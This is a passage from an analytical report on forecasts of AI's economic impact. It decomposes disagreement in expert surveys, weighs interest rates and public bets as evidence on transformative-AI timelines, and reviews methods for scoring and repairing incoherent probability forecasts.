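The average chance of rapid progress is 25%, and A contributes four-fifths of it. Pooled growth is therefore 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6% if progress is rapid and, by the same method, 2.24% otherwise. The square of the difference is 28.7. The four parts are:

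- **Uncertainty about effects**, the spread of each person's own forecast within a scenario: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47, or 8% of the total.
- **Disagreement about effects**, the spread between A's and B's means within a scenario: 0.19, or 3%.
- **Uncertainty about odds**, which exists because neither person knows which scenario will happen: 28.7 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 2 = 4.74, or 78%.
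- **Disagreement about odds**, which exists because one says 40% and the other 10%: 28.7 × 0.15² = 0.65, or 11%.

A and B therefore fit Cunningham's description, since they disagree more about AI than about its effects. The real economists do not:

| Outcome | Uncertainty about effects | Disagreement about effects | Uncertainty about odds | Disagreement about odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
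| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 81.0% | 15.3% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 73.7% | 25.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Top tenth's share of wealth, 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Top tenth's share of wealth, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

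Most of the variance comes from the typical economist being very unsure, not from disagreement among economists. The disagreement that remains is about effects. The AI experts, superforecasters and public show the same pattern, with disagreement about effects roughly 20 or more times as large as disagreement about odds for every outcome. AI experts were most divided on participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects made up 62% of the variance, the highest share for any group or outcome.

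### Why the odds count for so little

The economists disagree about AI. A quarter of them gave slow progress at least a 60% chance, and another quarter gave it less than 17%. This hardly shows up in the results because the method multiplies disagreement about the odds by the square of the difference that AI makes. For growth to 2030, the published shares imply that rapid progress adds only about one percentage point and that economists' odds typically differ from the average by about eight percentage points. Their disagreement about the odds therefore typically changes their growth forecasts by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

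With everything else unchanged, rapid progress would have to add roughly seven points for its odds to matter as much as its effects. Several AI insiders expect it to add at least that much. So Cunningham could be right about people who think advanced AI would transform the economy, while Karger and colleagues could be right about people who think it would not.

Some features of the method also make disagreement about AI look smaller. The economists differ most over the odds of slow versus moderate progress, but the method combines these scenarios and so counts that difference as disagreement about effects. The distortion is probably small, since the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. By a rough calculation, separating them would raise the share of variance due to disagreement about odds from 0.3% to 1% or 2%.

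Removing incoherent answers may matter more. The researchers dropped cases where someone's overall forecast was too narrow for their odds of rapid progress and their forecast for that scenario, because the variance left for the other scenario was then negative. These cases made up 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts by one count and 6% to 16% by another. They also made up 10% to 30% of AI experts' forecasts, up to 17% of superforecasters' and 22% to 42% of the public's. People who think rapid progress is fairly likely and would change a lot are most at risk of being dropped, because the term p(1 − p) × (rapid mean − other mean)² in the variance equation is largest for them. The odds also matter most for these people.

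The method can even reject a consistent forecaster. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects growth of 5% ± 2 if it happens and 2% ± 0.3 if it doesn't. The correct 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for overall growth are about 1.6%, 2.1% and 5.0%. A normal curve fitted to them by least squares is too narrow because it misses the long upper tail. The implied variance for the other scenario is then negative, so the method would drop this person's answers as incoherent.

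The researchers also capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions to stop a few outliers from dominating. At least a quarter of AI experts gave a middle estimate of 10% or more for the late 2040s under rapid progress, so the cap hides part of what they believe. It shrinks both the disagreement about AI and the disagreement about economics, but it is unclear which it shrinks more.

### How far beliefs about AI carry over

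Karger and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that doesn't use the fitted curves. They split every group at the same cut-off, a median probability of rapid progress, and compared the people above it with the rest. Economists above the cut-off forecast overall growth of 2.6% to 2030, and other economists forecast 2.2%. For the late 2040s the figures were 3.0% and 2.5%. Superforecasters on both sides of the cut-off made the same forecasts, and members of the public who thought rapid progress more likely expected lower growth to 2030 (2.2% against 2.5%).

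The difference of 0.4 points is larger than the economists' other answers imply. The published averages suggest that economists above the cut-off gave rapid progress a probability about 18 percentage points higher than the others did. Moving that much probability from slow to rapid progress adds 0.18 × (3.3 − 2.0), or about 0.2 points, to forecast growth. So these economists do seem to connect their views of AI with their growth forecasts, but they don't think the connection is strong.

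Economists' overall forecasts vary much more with their beliefs about AI's effects than with the odds they gave rapid progress. Those who expected growth of at least 5% to 2030 under rapid progress had a median overall forecast of 53.3% for participation in 2050, compared with 60.0% for the rest. When the economists are grouped by the odds they gave rapid progress, the forecasts differ by only two points, and unexpectedly, those who thought it more likely forecast higher participation.

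The shortened survey of LEAP panelists in February 2026 is perhaps the clearest evidence against Cunningham's view. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, and its median computer scientist gave it 15%. If progress was rapid, the computer scientists expected growth of 5.0% to 2030, compared with 3.0% for the economists. The computer scientists' overall growth forecast was also higher, at 3.0% against 2.5%, even though they thought rapid progress was less likely.

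Adoption doesn't explain such differences very well. In the main survey, the median economist expected AI to assist with 62% of work hours in 2050 under rapid progress, and the median AI expert expected 60%. The two groups also gave that scenario similar odds. But the AI experts expected growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, compared with the economists' 3.5%, so they disagree about how much economic value that use would produce. Slow adoption could explain modest forecasts to 2030, when economists expected AI to assist with only 24% of hours even if progress was rapid.

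The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 but not over the next two decades, so the economists may also disagree about how AI will develop during that time. One might assume that progress stops after 2030, and another that AI keeps improving until it surpasses everyone at everything. The method counts this disagreement about AI as disagreement about its economic effects. This could partly explain why disagreement about effects accounts for 12% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2030 but 40% for 2050.

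Karger and colleagues accept that people may have pictured the scenarios differently, but think this had a limited effect. In the written explanations, people who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This supports their view for 2030 but not for 2050. Some of the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts seem to have had far stronger AI in mind. Karger and colleagues report that this group wrote about breakthroughs in science and governance, and that some wondered whether expansion into space would count toward US GDP.

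Calling the disagreement "economic" therefore seems mostly right for the 2030 forecasts but doubtful for the 2050 ones. A future survey could test this by describing AI in 2045 as well as in 2030. If forecasters then disagreed much less about 2050, that would mean much of their current disagreement is about AI.

### A test with faster AI research

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute studied a similar question about more dramatic events. They asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

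They measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration means effective compute grows as much within two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

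The median specialist gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they were told to assume that AI would beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. So this one assumption removed most of their disagreement about the pace of AI.

The two groups did disagree about the effects on society. The questions covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the specialists' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them did not close.

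This seems to support Karger and colleagues only in part. People who assumed the same acceleration still disagreed about its effects, but part of the remaining gap is about AI, because the specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI would exist, while the superforecasters were split on this. The rest seems to be about the world, because the superforecasters also doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing physical and technical barriers and human intervention.

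The specialists gave every extreme event about the same probability as the acceleration itself. These answers are consistent only if the specialists think acceleration makes the events nearly certain, or if they expect many of the events to happen without it or after 2029.

The exact medians mean little because there were only 18 participants, and their forecasts sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. The gap between 18% and 0.5% is harder to dismiss, but the specialists were not a representative sample of AI experts, and people who choose to forecast AI may expect more from it than others do.

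### Whether the samples explain the conflict

Cunningham's list and the survey cover very different people. Cunningham's list is a collection of published forecasts, which includes the boldest ones because they attract attention. Moll and Imas cite it as evidence that AI insiders commonly predict double-digit growth. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that growth could reach 30% a year or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for an economy that doubles, perhaps every year, in the 2030s.

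Few people in the survey held such views. It included only 27 people from AI companies, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme beliefs about AI. But a larger sample, the 126 AI experts in the February LEAP survey, gave a similar median forecast for growth to 2030 under rapid progress (4.0%, compared with 3.7% in the main survey).

Differences between the samples can explain why Cunningham found a much wider range of forecasts, but they don't show that forecasters disagree mainly about the pace of AI. Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year, which is 7.5 to 12.5 points above the economists' overall forecast of 2.5% for the late 2040s. If the economists became certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise by one point, to 3.5%. The rest of the gap must come from different views of economics or from machines well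 beyond those in the rapid scenario, which nobody has yet asked economists about.

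## Short AI timelines checked against interest rates and bets

Some researchers look to the bond market for expectations about AI because investors, unlike survey respondents, can lose money if their forecasts of AI and of the economy conflict. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people who expect transformative AI soon should save less, which would push up long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting expected inflation). The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors can know. Real rates for 30 to 50 years ahead were low when they wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it.

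Their follow-up paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction.

### Why wealth and catastrophe both raise rates

Someone who saves one unit of consumption this year gets 1 + r units next year, where r is the real interest rate. People stop adding to their savings when the last unit saved is worth as much to them as the last unit spent. A unit next year is worth less than a unit now because people are impatient, and also because they expect to be richer and will need it less. If the value of an extra unit is proportional to C^(−θ), where C is consumption, the balance requires

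1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ.

Here ρ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and θ measures how much people want to smooth their consumption over time. For small rates this is close to the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg.

With impatience of 1% and θ equal to one, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives a rate of 11%.

The risk of catastrophe raises interest rates by making people value the future less. If there is a 1% chance each year that nobody will be alive to spend their savings, people discount the future by another 1% a year, and interest rates rise by about one percentage point.

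The example assumes that everyone is sure of the growth rate. If people think 2% and 10% growth are equally likely for the next 20 years, the 20-year interest rate is about 5.5%, well below the 7% it would be if they were certain of 6% growth, the average of the two. Bonds are worth more to their owners if growth turns out to be slow, so the possibility of slow growth affects the price more.

For the same reason, a small chance of an extreme outcome can change a bond's price only by a limited amount. At worst, the payment will be worthless to the bond's owner, because everyone is dead or so rich that extra money hardly matters. If the bond pays out in h years, a probability p of that outcome lowers its price by a fraction p and raises its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − p)/h.

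| Chance of an extreme outcome before the bond pays out | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 20-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 3.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 12 points | 7.7 points |

So real rates are good evidence that investors are not nearly certain of transformative AI within ten years, but poor evidence against their giving it a 20% chance within 30 years. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin similarly thinks that rates rule out extreme growth on a short horizon, but that growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3% would be hard to detect in them.

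### The evidence that growth moves rates

Earlier researchers mostly estimated real interest rates by subtracting a guess about inflation, often based on past inflation, from ordinary rates. Chow and colleagues mainly used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. For a larger sample, they subtracted professional forecasters' inflation predictions from ordinary bond yields. They then compared ten-year real rates with the same forecasters' ten-year growth predictions, from surveys covering 89 countries.

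For inflation-linked bonds, each additional percentage point of forecast growth was associated with a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher, and growth forecasts explained 21% to 27% of the variation in rates. In the larger sample, the association was about 0.2 points, and growth forecasts explained only 1% of the variation. When the researchers compared changes over time, the association was positive in every version of the analysis and averaged about 0.5 points, but growth forecasts explained at most 10% of the variation.

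These results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. If θ is 0.5, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the real rate by four points instead of eight, which would still be a very large change in the bond market. But nobody has data on how rates respond to an expected tenfold increase in growth, so the prediction extrapolates from a relationship estimated from ordinary variation.

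Chow and colleagues also found that high real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This evidence is weaker than it looks in the charts. The US data run from 1999 to 2022, long enough for only two non-overlapping ten-year periods. The paper was also meant to include a causal test based on patent announcements, but the November 2023 draft marks that part "in progress".

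Most of the evidence on how people would respond to expected catastrophe comes from individuals whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. It seems reasonable that fear of extinction would also reduce saving, but the comparison is imperfect because people who expect to die young usually have family who will outlive them.

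### Objections and replies

One objection is that few investors have thought about transformative AI. Chow and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if most savers are shortsighted, as long as market prices reflect expectations about the future. Traders who expect rates to rise can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back for less if rates do rise. If the yield on a 30-year bond with a single final payment rose from 2.75% to 3.75%, its price would fall by about a quarter. The traders could profit before transformative AI arrived, once other investors changed their minds.

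That could still take many years. Traders who are right too early may run out of money or lose their clients, and those who expect extinction can enjoy a profit only if they make it well beforehand. For people who believe in short timelines, investments such as AI companies are also more tempting than a bet against government bonds. So the reply shows that a few well-funded believers could move rates, but not that they have done so.

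A more serious problem is that the people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who get rich. Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows some households to fare better than others. In the model, AI that automates most human labor raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero and the extra return investors demand for holding stocks rises from 6% to more than 20%. People who fear losing their wages would want safe savings even in a booming economy.

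Ownership could also push rates the other way. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), households compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives because wealth has strategic value, and this competition raises interest rates long before any breakthrough. Whether ownership raises or lowers rates therefore depends on details that nobody can observe yet.

Chow and colleagues concede two other exceptions. If people care only about their consumption relative to others', growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. People also have no reason to save less if growth keeps bringing new goods worth saving for. In both cases, the prospect of extinction would still raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related complaint about treating economic growth as one thing when it takes different forms.

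Many forces besides AI move interest rates. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, estimates that changes in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the natural rate of interest in advanced economies by about five percentage points over half a century. The natural rate, written r\*, is the real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) notes that real returns seem to have fallen for centuries despite periods of high productivity. Chow and colleagues suspect that part of this decline reflects governments becoming safer borrowers, and they argue that a shock as large as transformative AI would outweigh all other influences on rates. The table above suggests that it would if investors were confident that transformative AI was coming, but not if they gave it only a modest chance.

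### Real yields in 2026

Real interest rates are no longer low. The US ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession* (2026) reported that long-term real yields had reached their highest level in more than two decades. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and September came from real rates rather than expected inflation.

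Chow and colleagues fitted a line to past real interest rates and later growth. Given the 2022 real rate of 1.6%, the line predicts growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, though they warned against taking it seriously. Extending the line to a real rate of 2.91% gives growth of about 4% a year. That is above the economists' overall forecast of 2.5% and close to the 4% to 5% that Moll and Imas regard as reasonable, but far below 30%.

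This reading assumes that expected growth caused the rise, and analysts disagree about that. A Reuters column attributes the rise to a long-term surge in productivity from AI. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) points to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Borrowing by AI companies reflects their own optimism, but it is little evidence of whether savers expect to be rich.

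Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits for high long-term yields. Those yields barely moved when AI stocks fell sharply in early November, although they should have dropped if AI investment had been holding them up. One week is a short test, though, and EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) fits his view less well. It describes three models that attribute much of the year's rise in yields to higher expected short-term rates, but differ on how much of it came from the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds.

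Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, argues that, judging by the 1990s boom, real interest rates are lower than one would expect if AI is about to raise productivity growth for years. Bond prices may therefore not fully reflect even a much more ordinary boom than the one Chow and colleagues describe.

### What happens when a new model comes out

Daily prices allow a sharper test because they show how yields move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term government bonds fell by an average of about 0.1 percentage points around the releases and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas the simple Ramsey argument predicts a rise.

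The result is moderately strong. If the releases had fallen on random dates in the same years, yields would change as much as they did within 15 trading days of a release about 4% of the time, and as much as they did within 30 trading days 13% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. A second method, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yields in time, gives 8% for the 15-day window and 15% for the 30-day window.

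Taken literally, the Ramsey approach implies that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the first reading would lower expected growth by about 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that investors watched AI improve for three years and concluded that the economy would barely grow. They could instead have become less afraid of a catastrophe, but the yearly probability they assigned to one would have had to fall by about three points, so they must have been very frightened in 2022.

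Other explanations for falling yields seem more plausible. AI news may shift wealth toward people who own stocks and save a lot, which raises demand for safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung and Paron, also questions whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. Research cited by Andrews and Farboodi suggests that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, making its debt safer. Under any of these explanations, yields could fall while investors expect faster growth.

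Whether yields rise or fall also seems to depend on the kind of model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of models that anyone can download.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, added up the changes in the natural rate of interest during three-day windows around AI releases. Their four estimates of the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in those windows, although estimates have risen by roughly one point since 2020. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch took their release dates from the earlier studies, so their result is a check on those findings, not independent confirmation.

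Companies' investment decisions point toward faster growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer high expected GDP growth, with great uncertainty, from how much technology companies spend on AI. People can therefore draw opposite conclusions about growth from market behavior, depending on whose behavior they study and which model they use.

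### Pairing forecasts on Metaculus

Andrews and Farboodi also compared bond yields with changes in a public forecast, the median date on a Metaculus question about general AI. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where it moved earlier. If Metaculus users and bond investors both believed that general AI would soon make everyone rich, yields should have risen most around those releases.

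Forecasts on Metaculus can also diverge from each other. Around the 13 releases that pushed the general-AI date back, forecasts on other questions, including one on whether a human-level AI would exist before 2040, still moved toward faster progress on average. These movements are compatible because the general-AI question requires a single system that has robotic abilities and passes a demanding conversation test and several tests of knowledge. A new chatbot could make human-level intelligence look closer without advancing robotics.

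Anyone who pairs an AGI question with an economic one has to match their definitions and deadlines carefully. Questions about nominal GDP can mislead because it includes inflation. Nominal GDP has to grow 7.2% a year to double in ten years. With 2% inflation, that takes real growth of about 5%, but with 4% inflation, only about 3%. A high probability of doubling could therefore reflect a forecast of high inflation.

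### The wager on output per person

The August 2026 wager on explosive growth avoids that problem. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms, which the bettors agreed on 15 and 16 August. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak is the highest level in any quarter up to one year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. For example, if output per person fell by 10% and then grew by 20% in a year, it would be only 8% above the old peak.

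The odds are four to one, in three separate bets:

| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The bettors use official US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures and count only humans in the population. A qualifying quarter settles the bets at once. The bettors adjust the payments for inflation and hold no money in escrow. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), a second-hand account, gave different stakes, $80,000 against $20,000, but the same four-to-one odds. It also listed some different participants.

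The bet on fast growth breaks even if such growth has a 20% chance, which can be compared with AGI forecasts. Suppose someone takes the bet because they expect to profit on average, thinks such growth needs AGI, and gives AGI a 50% chance by 2033. They must also think that if AGI arrives by then, the chance of a year of 15% growth before the bet's deadline is above 40%. The median LEAP expert gives AGI only a 20% chance even by 2039, so they should decline the bet unless they expect explosive growth without AGI.

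But the winnings, like a bond's payoff, would be worth less to people who had become richer. If fast growth made the winners twice as rich and an extra dollar worth half as much to them, they would need a 33% chance of winning to break even. Their opponents would find it correspondingly easier to pay, so the odds could understate how likely both sides think fast growth is. MacAskill's case is different because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.

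Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a bet on a different event. Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders bet on whether, by 2043, world output or energy use will exceed its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in a single year. A person can expect to win this bet and lose the August one without contradiction, since explosive growth might start in the late 2030s.

Unlike surveys, bets and bond prices show what people will risk money on, and bond prices do so every day. But a bond yield combines the beliefs of millions of people with their fears, their wealth and their view of the government's finances, so it cannot show whether any one investor's views are consistent. Researchers can check that by surveying the same person about AGI, about growth, and about growth if AGI arrives. The simplest way to get both kinds of evidence would be to put those three questions to the five people who signed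 the August bet and to traders of 30-year bonds.

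## How forecasting research measures and repairs incoherence

Asking one person linked questions can reveal inconsistencies in their answers. Psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have developed ways to judge how serious an inconsistency is and decide what to do about it, mostly in work on subjects other than AI and jobs.

### Sure losses and better scores

The classic argument against inconsistent probabilities comes from Bruno de Finetti. He proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no combination of bets at those odds would make the person who stated them lose whatever happens (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

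*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts are incoherent, because anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%.

Each probability can serve as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. A trader buys a ticket on a win by 1% or more from the forecaster for 40 cents. The trader then sells the forecaster a ticket on a win by 5% or more for 50 cents, and is 10 cents ahead. If the candidate wins by 5% or more, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If the candidate wins by between 1% and 5%, only the first ticket pays, and the forecaster owes the trader a dollar. Otherwise neither ticket pays. The forecaster loses at least 10 cents in every case. Andrews proposes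 measuring incoherence by the largest profit per ticket that a trader can guarantee, which here is 10 cents over two tickets, or 5 cents per ticket.

The argument assumes that people will buy or sell at the probability they state, as Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, point out. Survey respondents make no such promise. But incoherent forecasts also get worse scores than they need to, and that argument involves no betting. The Brier score penalizes a forecast by the square of its distance from what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. Changing both forecasts to 45% lowers the total penalty in every possible case:

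| Election result | Penalty for 40% and 50% | Penalty for 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate wins by 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Candidate wins by 1% to 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Any other result | 0.410 | 0.405 |

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens, and that no coherent forecast can be beaten this way. Their result covers all proper scoring rules, which are rules under which people expect their best score if they report what they believe. Under the Brier score, which is one such rule, someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.2425 for reporting 65%.

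Both arguments apply only to forecasts held by the same person. If one expert had said 40% and another 50%, a trader who bet with both could be sure of a profit, but neither expert would be sure to lose. The same is true of the AI researchers who forecast dates for all tasks and for all occupations, because each of them answered only one of the questions. But a reader who adopts both published forecasts would be sure to lose to such a trader.

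### Repairing a forecast by projection

The proof by Predd and colleagues also provides a method of repair. The two election forecasts can be plotted as a point in a square, with the chance of a 1% win along the bottom and the chance of a 5% win up the side. The three possible results are corners of the square: neither event, the 1% win alone, and both. Coherent forecasts fill the triangle between those corners, and the point for 40% and 50% is just outside it. Projection moves the point to the nearest place in the triangle, which is 45% and 45%. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the point to the corner for the actual result. Projection brings the point closer to all three corners, so it lowers the penalty whatever the result.

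The same method works for the forecasts about tasks and occupations. Grace and colleagues' published curve for machines doing every task reaches 50% in 2047. Their curve for occupations reaches 10% in 2037 and, in Adamczewski's reconstruction, 20% in 2051. A straight line between those two points gives about 17% in 2047. The ordering rule requires the chance for occupations to be at least as high as the chance for tasks. The nearest pair that satisfies the rule is 33.5% for both.

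| What machines can do in 2047 | Penalty for 50% (tasks) and 17% (occupations) | Penalty for 33.5% and 33.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Every task and every occupation | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Every occupation but not every task | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Every task but not every occupation | 0.28 | 0.55 |

The repaired pair is better in the first three rows and much worse in the last. Projection leaves out the last row because it rests on the assumption that machines able to do every task can do every occupation. It also requires that respondents accept this assumption, though nobody asked them whether they do. If a researcher thinks a job is more than its tasks, the original numbers may be coherent, and the repair would replace a real belief with a mistaken one.

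Only the question about tasks assumed that science would continue undisturbed. If respondents thought this had an 80% chance of happening, the chance they gave for occupations would only need to be at least 0.8 times the chance they gave for tasks. The coherent pair nearest to their answers would then be about 39% for tasks and 31% for occupations.

Projection also adjusts both forecasts equally, although one may be much better than the other. Weighting each forecast by the number of people who gave it (1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations) gives about 40% for both. Using a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, gives 31%. The choice of weights therefore matters more here than the choice of scoring rule, and the two forecasts alone give no basis for choosing the weights.

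Yuan and colleagues warn that projection can make an accurate forecast worse. If the candidate's true chances were 40% for a 1% win and 30% for a 5% win, the forecaster had the 1% win exactly right, and projection would move that forecast away from 40%. The guarantee covers only the total penalty, so someone who cares only about when machines will do every task has no guarantee that 33.5% is better than 50%.

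Repairing every year this way would merge the two curves into one wherever the curve for tasks is higher, much like Adamczewski's pooled forecast. Describing the merged curve as what AI researchers believe would be a mistake, since perhaps hardly any of them believe it.

### Giving coherent people more weight

Projection makes everyone's answers coherent but gives careful and careless forecasters equal weight. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) gave more weight to people whose answers needed less repair. They asked 58 psychology students for the probabilities of four statements on each of 60 topics. For example, the four statements about the moon landings were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin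 should add up to the probability for "one of the two".

A person's incoherence, ι, is the distance between the stated probabilities p and the repaired ones y:

ι = √((p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²)

One common weight is e^(−βι), where ι is the distance of a person's answers from coherence, and a larger β reduces the weight of incoherent answers more. If one person's answers are 0.05 from coherence and another's are 0.30 away, the first person counts 1.3 times as much when β is 1 and 12 times as much when β is 10.

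Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the students' answers in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. They repaired all the answers first, so that any further improvement came from the weights. Weighting cut the average error by up to 21.4% compared with plain averaging. In another group of 2,858 people, who had estimated probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle, the reduction was up to 38.0%. These are the best results from many combinations of weights and group sizes, so the reductions in a new survey should be smaller.

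The 21.4% figure may also overstate the method's benefit. Collins and colleagues measured error by absolute distance, which Predd and colleagues use as their example of an improper rule. Under that rule, someone who believes a statement is 60% likely to be true can expect a better score by reporting 65%. Heavy weighting often favored people who were both coherent and certain, and absolute distance rewards certainty when most of those people are right. This objection does not apply to the turtle task, where the correct answers were themselves probabilities.

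Real forecasts also provide some support. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* describes a test on nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the repaired forecasts significantly more accurate.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested repair on the judgments of 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts judged how likely a fictional prisoner was to belong to each of four tribes, using statistics about the tribes. Repairing their probabilities and then averaging them cut the error by 61%. A standard technique that intelligence agencies teach for weighing hypotheses did not help. Unlike people forecasting employment in 2050, though, the analysts had the information they needed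 to calculate the right answer.

### Why spacing the questions helps

Karvetski and colleagues gave some students all four statements on a topic in a row. Other students responded to one statement on every topic before seeing a second statement on any of them. Coherence weighting worked better when the statements were spaced out, although spacing makes it harder to respond coherently.

Coherence is a better sign of knowledge when related questions are spaced apart, and Collins and colleagues explain why convincingly. Someone who doesn't know that Armstrong was the first person on the moon can still make answers to adjacent questions add up but will struggle when the questions are 60 apart, whereas someone who knows will answer coherently at any spacing.

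Some people give coherent answers by accident. In the turtle experiments, four participants answered 50% to every question, which made their answers perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. Under the most severe weighting, enlarging the group from 25 to 100 sometimes made the result worse, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four.

Similarly, in an economic survey, a respondent who forecasts 2.5% growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and 2.5% overall, passes every test of whether the scenario forecasts fit the overall one. That person may have thought hard and concluded that AI will not affect growth, or may have copied one number four times. Weighting economists by coherence would favor both kinds of respondent and pull the group's forecast toward AI having no effect, so it seems a poor way to produce a headline forecast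 about AI and the economy, at least until researchers can tell the two apart.

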